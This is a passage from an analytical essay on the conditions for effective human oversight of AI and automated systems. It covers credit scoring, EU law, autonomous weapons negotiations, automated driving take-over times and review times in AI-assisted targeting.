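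Competence deserves its own row, even if Sterz and colleagues are right that it is not logically separate, because the system's developer may not control it. The company that builds a credit model can supply a clear display, but the lender chooses and trains the clerk who reads it. Self-control fits here only partly, because training can help people notice when their attention is slipping but cannot make the work less tedious.

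The law mostly does not require the people who oversee automated decisions to have good motives. Sterz and colleagues found little direct equivalent of such a requirement in the AI Act, which regulates what people do rather than what they intend. The Act's penalties give companies a strong incentive to comply, but they affect an employed clerk only through the employer. Criminal law does consider intentions, though usually after the harm has occurred. It is understandable that the law mostly leaves motives out, because it is much harder to test whether a clerk cares about the applicants than whether a stop button works.

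The law could do more about the working conditions that affect overseers' motives. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI worked, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers. Nothing suggests that they had bad intentions, but working under such conditions could weaken an overseer's good intentions.

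### Necessity and sufficiency

"If and only if" means that oversight is effective when the person overseeing meets all four conditions and ineffective when that person lacks any of them.

Teamwork complicates the claim that each of the four conditions is necessary. Suppose an analyst notices that a credit model is producing wrong scores but has no authority to change them, while a manager has the authority but never looks at the scores. If the analyst tells the manager in time, they can fix the problem together. Once she knows, the manager meets all four conditions, so each could still be necessary, but her knowledge depends on a colleague and a line of communication that the definition does not mention.

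Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on the four conditions and allow more for oversight shared among several people. In their framework, a radiologist might correct a single report while developers watch for a gradual decline in accuracy and a compliance officer can order retraining. But when they applied the framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers.

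Tracing seems to require the opposite, because one person must have both understanding and responsibility. Article 36's position suggests a way to reconcile the two. It accepts that information may come from many people and systems, but insists that it must be brought together at some point for an informed judgement. An organisation can therefore divide up the monitoring, as long as whoever decides gets the combined information.

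Weapons that operate without supervision are a harder case for the claim that the four conditions are necessary. Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision may be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, for example when a weapon attacks only objects and the limits on the weapon and its surroundings give enough certainty that civilians are safe. Nobody then meets the four conditions while the weapon operates. Sterz and colleagues say their definition can apply to many roles, so it could cover the commander who set the limits. The claim is compatible with this case only if oversight includes decisions that people make before the system starts.

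The sufficiency claim is partly true by definition, because the conditions require "sufficient" knowledge and power. A clerk might have a complete file, a working override, an hour to spare and the intention to decide correctly, yet still misread a payslip. Either her knowledge was insufficient, which nobody could have said before the mistake, or she met all four conditions and still failed. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as intentional, since different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. But they don't say how much is enough in a given setting, which a court or an inspector would have to decide.

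Gaube and colleagues diagnose such failures more precisely by requiring that the relevant signs be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer must also be able to intervene, and intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. The clerk had the payslip and looked at it, but failed to interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a well-equipped overseer does not count as effective until there is evidence of that reduction.

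The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those with one. These results describe feelings, not actual knowledge, but they suggest that taking away an overseer's power could also weaken their understanding of the situation. Checking each condition separately may therefore make human control look more effective than it is.

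AI agents pose the most serious problem for the claim that the four conditions are sufficient for effective control. Baum and colleagues, two of whom also helped to develop the conditions, imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It declines each meeting for a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students, whom the professor feels a duty to mentor. She could meet all four conditions for each refusal and still miss the pattern. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a weekly review would come too late for that week's students.

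Their solution is for her to specify in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects the results and revises these instructions. The definition still holds if she is said to have lacked epistemic access to the pattern, but it doesn't show how to fix the failure, because more information about any single refusal would not have helped her. Lenders have the same problem when each refusal looks reasonable but the refusals cluster in one neighbourhood. A clerk who reviews files one at a time is unlikely to notice the cluster, but a rule set in advance could pause the system once refusals there passed a certain level.

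## Adequate information about the system and the case

Suppose a lender tells its clerk that 4% of its credit model's refusals are mistakes. She should expect about four wrong refusals in every 100, but she cannot tell which ones they are without opening the files. Even then, a wrong refusal may look ordinary unless she knows what kind of mistake the model tends to make.

An overseer needs to know what the system can do, how often it fails and under what conditions. They also need to know the facts of the case, such as those about a particular applicant, aircraft or stretch of road. Different people usually have these two kinds of knowledge. A manufacturer can measure failure rates in testing, while the user or the person affected often knows the facts of the case. Weapons law mostly requires knowledge of the case, and the AI Act mostly requires knowledge of the system. Data protection law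 covers some of both, but it gives the information to the applicant rather than to the clerk overseeing the decision.

### Predictability in the weapons talks

Article 57 of the 1977 protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. For the air-defence crew, that means comparing the radar track with whatever else they have, such as flight plans and transponder signals, in the 50 seconds available. The protocol does not require the crew to know how the battery's software behaves, and a state can carry out the legal review that Article 36 requires without telling them anything. Still, nobody can weigh the expected harm to civilians without some idea of what the weapon will do, so the law seems to assume this knowledge. In Geneva, governments argued about whether to make the requirement explicit.

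An early version of the expert group's draft called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The battery would be predictable if the crew could tell in advance how it will react to, say, an airliner with a broken transponder. It would be reliable if it consistently performed as intended, and explainable if someone could give the reasons for a launch in terms the crew can understand. The meaning of "traceable" was in dispute.

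The draft that the CCW GGE on LAWS produced in December 2025 no longer contained the clause. Instead, it prohibited the use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. States were also to provide understandable interfaces and to use realistic simulations, guidance and training to make sure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Human Rights Watch asked for the clause to be restored, arguing that human control over force is not meaningful without those four characteristics.

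The draft of 7 July 2026 restored the clause. The ICRC wanted states to keep both the clause and the prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate, because together they put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

The duty to ensure that a weapon functions predictably and the duty to anticipate its effects overlap less than they appear to. A landmine functions with perfect predictability, exploding when someone steps on it, but whoever lays it cannot anticipate who that will be. A rather erratic underwater drone, by contrast, might have effects that a commander can anticipate well enough if the only other vessel within 50 kilometres is an enemy warship. Engineers have to build in predictable functioning, which requires knowledge of the system, while anticipating effects also requires knowledge of the case. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one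 delegation defended the word "anticipated" by pointing out that the legal standard is prospective and does not demand perfect prediction.

On 2 September, two days before the group adopted its report, delegations reviewed the clause again, according to another United Nations transcript. The United Arab Emirates had asked how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. France proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Australia, Singapore and Japan agreed. Either word would have indicated that the standard varies, without defining it. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It also thought that some delegations had misread "traceable" to mean that a weapon can be traced to an accountable person, whereas engineers use the word to mean that the data and logic behind an AI system's output can be reconstructed. Ukraine considered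 the clause common sense, because any responsible user would want such a weapon to be predictable and reliable.

Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, made the most useful contribution. It accepted that the four labels were unclear and that predictability is not a separate rule of humanitarian law, but argued that the rules on precautions and excessive harm presume that an attacker can foresee what an attack will do. It proposed spreading the substance of the labels across the report, and found that the draft already did most of this. The references to anticipated effects covered predictability, and those to understanding covered explainability. Only traceability was largely missing, and a sentence about keeping operational logs would have dealt with that.

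The next morning the chair circulated a revision that kept the disputed terms, explained what they required and softened the related duty. According to the United Nations transcript, he reasoned that states cannot easily ensure that anyone understands a weapon, so they should ensure that it *can* be understood. He acknowledged the objection that the terms were not agreed in humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation. The objection evidently prevailed, because the report adopted on 4 September contains none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch listed the deletion among the changes that had weakened the report.

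The remaining text, as In den Bosch described it to the United Nations meeting the following week, requires that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood. If Utrecht University was right, the deletion matters less than it seems to, since nobody can understand the anticipated effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. The loss of reliability is more serious, because a weapon that mistakes one bus in ten for a tank may still be well understood. Humanitarian law would still restrict where a commander could use it, but the report no longer calls for states to build a more reliable one. The phrase "can be understood" is also weak, because a weapon might meet the requirement if its engineers could understand it but its crew could not.

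The disagreement extends beyond Geneva. Rain Liivoja, a law professor in Queensland, finds that national policies on military AI also largely avoid the word "predictability", according to a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

The report also leaves open who has to supply the information. Human Rights Watch noted that the final version removes references to design and development, which is when much of the knowledge about a system arises. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated before the adoption its understanding that nothing in the report requires anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. An army can still demand test results from a manufacturer in the purchase contract, but the crew then depends on how well somebody negotiated that contract years earlier. The programme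 that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, published for the talks included a briefing that described procurement as the phase when states specify how people and machines will interact.

### Instructions for use

The AI Act does name a supplier. Under Article 13, the provider must design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions for use, which have to be concise, complete, correct and clear. For a credit model, the main contents would be:

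- the model's intended purpose
- its tested level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- circumstances of use, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs
- where applicable, what it can do to help explain its outputs
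- the measures for human oversight, including any technical aids to interpretation

Nearly all of this is information about the system. A lender that received such instructions would learn, for instance, that the model is less accurate for people who have recently moved to the country, and could send their applications to a clerk. It would not learn anything about any particular applicant it had refused.

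Article 14(4) concerns the individual overseer rather than the deployer. Point (a) requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Both apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (a) is about the system, while point (c) comes closer to the case, because the clerk has to interpret a particular score. But she can interpret it correctly without knowing whether the data behind it are true. If she reads 455 as "high risk of default, mainly because of two unpaid debts", she has interpreted the output as point (c) requires, even if the debts are not the applicant's.

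The Act gives little detail on how explainable a model must be. The words "where applicable" suggest that a provider whose model produces no explanations has nothing to describe under that heading, although the provider must still meet the general requirement that deployers can interpret the output. A court might reasonably conclude that some models are too opaque for credit decisions, but Article 13 does not state this outright.

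Under Article 26, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty concerns the data in general, so a set of records could be representative of all borrowers and still contain one person's debts in another person's file.

Credit scoring exposes a further gap in the Act, under which the provider is meant to inform the deployer, who in turn informs the overseer. If a credit agency builds a model, runs it itself and sells only the scores, it is arguably both provider and deployer. The lender might then not count as a deployer, since it never uses the system under its own authority. In that case the agency would owe the instructions to itself, and the lender's clerk, the person most likely to be called the human in the process, would have no claim to them under Article 13.

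UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated car on the motorway to show the driver whether the system is active, whether it has failed and when the driver has to take over. The display has to convey these facts about the present situation at a glance. The driver has to learn about the system itself before the journey, for example that it cannot handle roadworks, because there is no time to read a manual during a takeover.

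### Meaningful information about the logic involved

Under the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision of the kind that Article 22 covers have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 of the regulation require the controller to provide this when it collects or obtains the data, so it can only be general at that stage. Article 15 lets people ask for it later, when there may be an actual decision to explain. (Confusingly, these are different from Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act.)

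In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled on how much information a person can demand under Article 15. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to judge her not creditworthy. An Austrian court held that the agency had not adequately explained the assessment. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that decision declined to do so because it believed the agency had done enough, and CK went back to court.

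The CJEU held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that her score would have been above the lender's threshold without one of the recorded debts.

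Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court held that if an agency believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

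The ruling gives applicants something quite close to knowledge of the case, because an explanation of the principles "actually applied" must concern their own data. But the explanation is owed to the person affected. A clerk who reviews the refusal cannot invoke Article 15, so the applicant may know more than the clerk. This may not matter much in a review after the decision, since the applicant can give the clerk the explanation. It matters more in a review before the decision, when the applicant does not yet know that anything has gone wrong.

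The European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and a review without it would probably count as token involvement. A lender that wants to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR therefore has a reason to give this data to the clerk who reviews its decisions. But the guidelines do not oblige an outside agency to supply it, and an agency that sells a three-digit score may prefer not to.

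### Explanations and errors

Both the AI Act and the GDPR assume that explanations are useful to the people who receive them. Empirical studies of whether explanations help an overseer notice a wrong output have had fairly discouraging results.

In an early randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors and other clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in a series of written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from an ordinary model and from models deliberately biased, for instance, to favour pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some participants also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the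 model, which should have revealed that it was relying on the wrong areas. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heat maps, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

Heat maps are hard to read. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, tested explanations in plain language instead. In the experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it cited sources. Explanations made participants rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

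A study at Google DeepMind found something similar among people who checked AI outputs for factual errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave these reviewers an AI assistant and varied how it presented its help. Displaying the assistant's verdict, confidence and explanation led reviewers to trust it too much. Reviewers were better at judging when to trust it if they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

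None of these experiments involved loans, and a lender's clerk might be more careful than someone answering quiz questions for a small payment. Even so, the two studies from 2025 agree that it helps to give overseers sources, which they can check independently. An explanation gives an overseer reasons to accept the output, but a fluent one can sound as good for a wrong answer as for a right one. Fok and Weld made much the same argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), writing that explanations help people make better decisions only in so far as they let people verify the AI's answer.

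Knowledge of the system can still help. In the workshops that Faas and colleagues held on checking an AI's marks, participants had a sample solution, the students' answers and the marks, which is close to complete information about each case, but they had little information about where the AI tended to go wrong. One approach they preferred to checking every answer was to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and use these to look for unjustified marks. The workshops recorded preferences and did not measure how many errors participants caught, but the preference makes sense. Participants could use knowledge of the system to decide where to look, though they still needed the student's answer to see whether a mark was wrong.

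### A score based on another person's debts

Suppose the lender's threshold is 500 and the woman who applied for a loan scored 455. Two unpaid debts, of €2,300 and €4,100, lowered her score. They belong to another woman with the same name who used to live at the applicant's address, and the credit agency merged the two records by mistake. The model worked as designed, and a low score would have been right for someone who had those debts.

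An explanation of the score could easily make matters worse here. A common method shows how many points each factor added to or subtracted from the result, so the clerk might read "unpaid debts: minus 105". This describes the calculation accurately and gives her a convincing reason to confirm the refusal. To notice the mistake, she would have to see the data behind that figure.

| What the clerk needs to see | Who has it | How the law might bring it to her |
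|---|---|---|
| Each debt, with its creditor, date and amount | The agency | The applicant can request her data under the GDPR and pass them on |
| The name, birth date and address on each debt, and how the agency matched it to the applicant | The agency | The same request, though an authority or court may first have to weigh the other woman's privacy |
| The applicant's own account of what she has borrowed | The applicant | Her right to express a view, if she has one under Article 22 |
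| The score without the two debts | The agency | The agency may offer this as its explanation to the applicant |
| How often the agency merges records wrongly, and for whom | The agency or the model's developer | AI Act instructions from December 2027, if they cover the matching and reach the lender |

Only the last row concerns knowledge of the system, and it is easy to miss. If the agency matches records in a database before the data reach the model, the model's tested accuracy may not reflect matching errors. The clerk could then have excellent instructions for the model but no warning that records of people with common names may be mismatched.

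The first four rows concern the case, and in each of them the legal route depends on the applicant, who has to learn of the refusal, ask the right company for the right information and recognise that the debts are not hers. A clerk who could see the information in the second row might notice within a minute that the birth dates differ. The clerk could then ask for a new score without the two debts. If it came out at 560, the mistake would have decided the case. At 480, the lender would have another reason to refuse, but the agency would still have to correct the record.

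## Enough time to judge and act

A clerk with the right records in front of her still needs a minute or so to compare two birth dates. If her employer allows her ten seconds, the records are of little use. For any overseer, the condition is an inequality:

*time until the outcome becomes irreversible ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to carry out the decision*

The time on the left starts when the overseer could first learn of the problem. It ends at the last moment when acting would still help, which is usually before the harm occurs. A driver who brakes five metres from a wall at motorway speed acts before the crash but too late to prevent it. The time to carry out a decision includes the time the machine takes to respond, such as how long the car takes to stop after the driver brakes.

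Adding the times on the right can overstate the total, because people may start braking before they understand what is wrong. Using average times understates it, because many overseers need longer than the average.

### A missile, a car and 300 files

The figures in these three examples are illustrative.

Suppose hills hide an incoming missile from the air-defence battery until it is 20 kilometres away. At 700 metres a second, it arrives in 28.6 seconds. If detection, launch and interception take 21 seconds, the crew has 7.6 seconds to work out what the object is and decide. If the radar had picked it up at 35 kilometres, as in the first section, the crew would have had 29 seconds. If time runs out, the outcome depends on whether the crew has set the battery to wait for approval.

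A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. A driver who is reading a book when the car signals the driver to take over has to make sense of the road while the car covers that distance.

A reviewer with 300 loan files in a 7.5-hour shift has 90 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If 20 difficult files take her ten minutes each, she has 54 seconds for each of the others. This limit comes from a workload condition: the number of files multiplied by the average time per file cannot exceed the length of the shift. Nothing irreversible happens after 90 seconds, since the lender could usually reverse a refusal the following week. If a proper review takes six minutes, she can handle 75 files and the lender needs four reviewers.

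### Numbers in the law

Of the laws compared here, only UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, gives the overseer's time in seconds.

| Law | Time for the overseer | Nearest wording |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | A number | Ten seconds before the car starts to stop itself, except after a severe failure |
| 1977 protocol, Article 57 | Implied | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, and cancel an attack if the target proves not to be military |
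| December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons | Implied | People can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Implied | Overseers must be able to understand the system and intervene, and must have the "necessary support" |
| Machinery Regulation | Implied | A supervisor can receive warnings and stop the machine remotely |
| California's rules | Implied | The reviewer must analyse the output along with other relevant information |
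| GDPR, Article 22 | Silent | A right to "human intervention" |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Silent | "Meaningful human involvement" |

Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a controller such as a lender normally has one month to respond to a person's request. This deadline sets a maximum response time but no minimum time for review, so a ten-second review on the last day would meet it.

The weapons draft has a similar weakness. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) uses "and/or" to join timely deactivation and mechanisms with which a weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A weapon with a self-destruct timer might therefore comply even if nobody had time to stop it. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed restrictions on time, space and the number of engagements among the key elements of the September draft. But a limit on how long a weapon may operate does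 not determine how long a person has to judge an attack, since a drone allowed to fly for an hour can find and hit a truck within two seconds.

At the expert group's last session, Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that air-defence systems face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to act on their judgement whenever the law requires one, including when circumstances change. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no thresholds for area or duration. When the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that the report does not require constant direct human control at every phase of use,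 according to another United Nations transcript.

Singapore's objection is convincing for the 7.6 seconds, but much less so for a weapon that searches for hours, because its crew has time to notice that a convoy has entered the area and to reconsider.

### The hand-over in UN Regulation No. 157

The version of the lane-keeping rules that took effect in January 2023, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), sets out a sequence for returning control to the driver:

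1. The system issues a transition demand, which is the request to take over. Any film or other distraction on the car's own displays stops.
2. The car keeps driving itself. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it.
3. After four seconds at the latest, the system escalates the warning.
4. If the driver has still not taken over, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, though no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

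The driver can take over at any point in this sequence. The system must also monitor whether the driver is available, so that the driver notices a demand sooner. It checks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it does not find them, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

Under the regulation's general standard, the demand must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition. The ten seconds only determine how soon the car may start to stop itself, so the hazard may be less than ten seconds away. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver does nothing. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds and about 163 metres while braking, or roughly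 520 metres in all.

Roadworks usually count as an unplanned event, so the system demands that the driver take over when it detects them. If a lorry has dropped its load 150 metres ahead, the driver does not have ten seconds to respond. The system must brake or swerve by itself, since the regulation requires it to handle all situations while it is active. After a severe failure, the system may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre at once.

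The regulation thus has the car do something fairly safe when the driver is too slow. A lender could similarly leave an application pending until someone has reviewed it. For the missile crew, neither firing nor holding fire is safe when nobody knows what the object is.

### Measured take-over times

Ten seconds seems generous compared with the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds found in an analysis of 520 results. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on handing control back to drivers, cites this earlier analysis and measures take-over time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers generally identify that input by a small turn of the steering wheel or by pressure on the brake.

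The spread is more important for safety. The results in that analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and each of them was itself the average for one test condition, as *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) makes clear. Individual drivers must have varied even more. The distributions also have a long tail of slow drivers. These are some of the results that Liang and colleagues collected:

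| Drivers and conditions | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Young, no other task, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Young, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 | 1.84 |

Company records of 1,143 take-overs in real cars gave a much lower average of 1.14 seconds, probably because the drivers were test drivers watching the road. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which drivers who were not under time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Under Regulation No. 157, a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour could stop itself within about 19 seconds of the demand to take over, so it might have stopped on the motorway before the slowest of those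 drivers took control.

A driver's first input also does not show that they have understood the situation. Researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, and one early study found that these drivers had a poor grasp of what was happening around them. Liang and colleagues therefore define the time a car should allow as the take-over time plus a buffer. The studies they compared suggested allowing 5 to 15 seconds, with an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average take-over time. They also warn against allowing too much time, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

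Some drivers take the controls without regaining control of the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that some participants pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases on real roads in which a driver-assistance system switched off while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the hand-over than in the five seconds before. This suggests that the danger often keeps growing for a moment after a person takes over. The figures cannot show whether ten seconds is enough for someone reading a book, because these drivers were supposed to be watching the road throughout and many intervened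 without any request.

Some cars don't give the driver enough time to judge and act. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane.

### Review times in AI-assisted targeting

The best-known figure for review time in war comes from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One source described personally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. A check of the target's sex would miss any man the system had wrongly linked to a militant group.

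The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In a statement quoted by the Washington Times (2024), the IDF said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that its analysts must independently verify each target. In its reply to the Guardian, it said it attacks only military targets and operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

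The film *NAZA*, for which 24 Israeli insiders spoke anonymously, revived the dispute in September 2026 (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). A military official answered that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had worked only in the first (i24NEWS, *IDF*, 2026). The army again denied letting AI select targets (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026).

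These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. An army can require independent verification while some officers spend 20 seconds on it, and reviewers at a later stage may have taken longer. But the replies don't seem to include a review time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems. The 20 seconds is therefore best read as one officer's description of their own practice early in the war, not as an average for the army.

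In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical opinion piece, Ben Daniel (2026) blames political demand for the time pressure. The piece repeats an Israeli newspaper's account that, two days into the war, the prime minister asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. The army later said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days.

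That is about 430 targets a day. Reviewing each for twenty minutes would take about 143 hours a day, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts. This estimate is rough, because it leaves out gathering intelligence, and many of those targets may have had nothing to do with Lavender. Still, an army that can strike 430 targets a day could surely find 18 reviewers. It could also check days before an attack whether a man was a militant, leaving only questions such as who else was in the house for the last minutes.

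Less is known about the wars of 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February, forces using the AI-enabled Maven Smart System struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (Georgia Tech, 2026) cites the Washington Post for a similar first-day figure. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

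A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not measure how long each review took, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the first day's list months earlier. Calculating that time would require the number of reviewers and the hours they spent, and neither figure seems to be public.

### Time limits that an organisation can change

A simple test for any time limit is whether more staff or a slower pace would give the overseer longer. Neither would help the missile crew, because physics and the battery's design fix the 7.6 seconds once the missile appears. If that is too short, the crew has to rely on limits set in advance. The lender could double the loan reviewer's 90 seconds by hiring a second reviewer or sending half as many files.

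Targeting involves both kinds of time limit. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and a commander who waits for a longer review may lose soldiers or civilians to the next salvo. An apartment building stays where it is, so a commander who gives both targets the same 20 seconds is applying a limit to the building that only the launcher justifies.

Even physical limits on time often reflect an earlier choice. Regulation No. 157 originally restricted automated lane keeping to 60 kilometres an hour, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. The later increase to 130 kilometres an hour more than doubled that distance. An army chooses where to put its radar, and moving the radar to higher ground can sometimes give the crew more time than buying a faster computer would.

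How far a lack of time counts as an excuse should also depend on what caused it. Many states read "feasible" in Article 57 of the 1977 protocol as practicable in the circumstances at the time. A crew with 7.6 seconds can reasonably rely on that reading. A headquarters that caused the time pressure by demanding more targets than its staff could check has a weaker case, although a commander could answer that the tempo itself had military value.

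Civilian regulators can more easily check whether reviewers have enough time, because employers keep records of the workload. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court wanted proof that the reviewers had done real work. A lender whose rota gives each reviewer 300 files per shift, or about 90 seconds per file, would have to explain what a reviewer can do in that time.

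## Competence, training and resistance to automation bias

A lender that gives its reviewer six minutes per file instead of 90 seconds may still get poor reviews. The reviewer may not know how to read a credit record, or may have seen the model be right so often that she no longer opens the records. Training is the usual answer to both problems, but it works much better for lack of skill than for overreliance on the model.

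### Who has to train whom

The 1977 protocol requires commanders to make sure that their troops know their duties under humanitarian law, but this legal training does not teach an air-defence crew how the battery's software behaves. By 2023, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) had asked for adequate training of operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The group's December 2025 draft went further and called for everyone in the responsible chain of command, not only operators, to learn what the weapon can and cannot do. Including commanders is sensible, since a well-trained operator can do little about a commander who overestimates the weapon and sends it to the wrong place.

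But the draft says only that states "should" provide this training. Reaching Critical Will reported that in January 2026 some participants worried that AI systems change continuously and wanted the text to require new training after modifications. The draft called for a legal review when an update significantly affects targeting, but not for retraining the crew. A crew could therefore go into combat with lawful software that behaves differently from the version they trained on.

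The report that states adopted in September probably still refers to both training and automation bias. Human Rights Watch did not list either among the things that Russia, the United States and others had removed, though the summary by In den Bosch in a United Nations transcript mentions a broad range of measures to reduce risk without naming them.

Data protection law covers reviewer competence in less detail. Under the European guidelines on Article 22, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result, but Levitina points out that the GDPR itself sets no quality requirements for the people who make or review decisions. The loan applicant has to accept whichever reviewer the lender provides. Levitina proposes that organisations assess their reviewers' performance in the impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for automated decisions. A lender would then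 have to record the error rates of both its clerk and its model.

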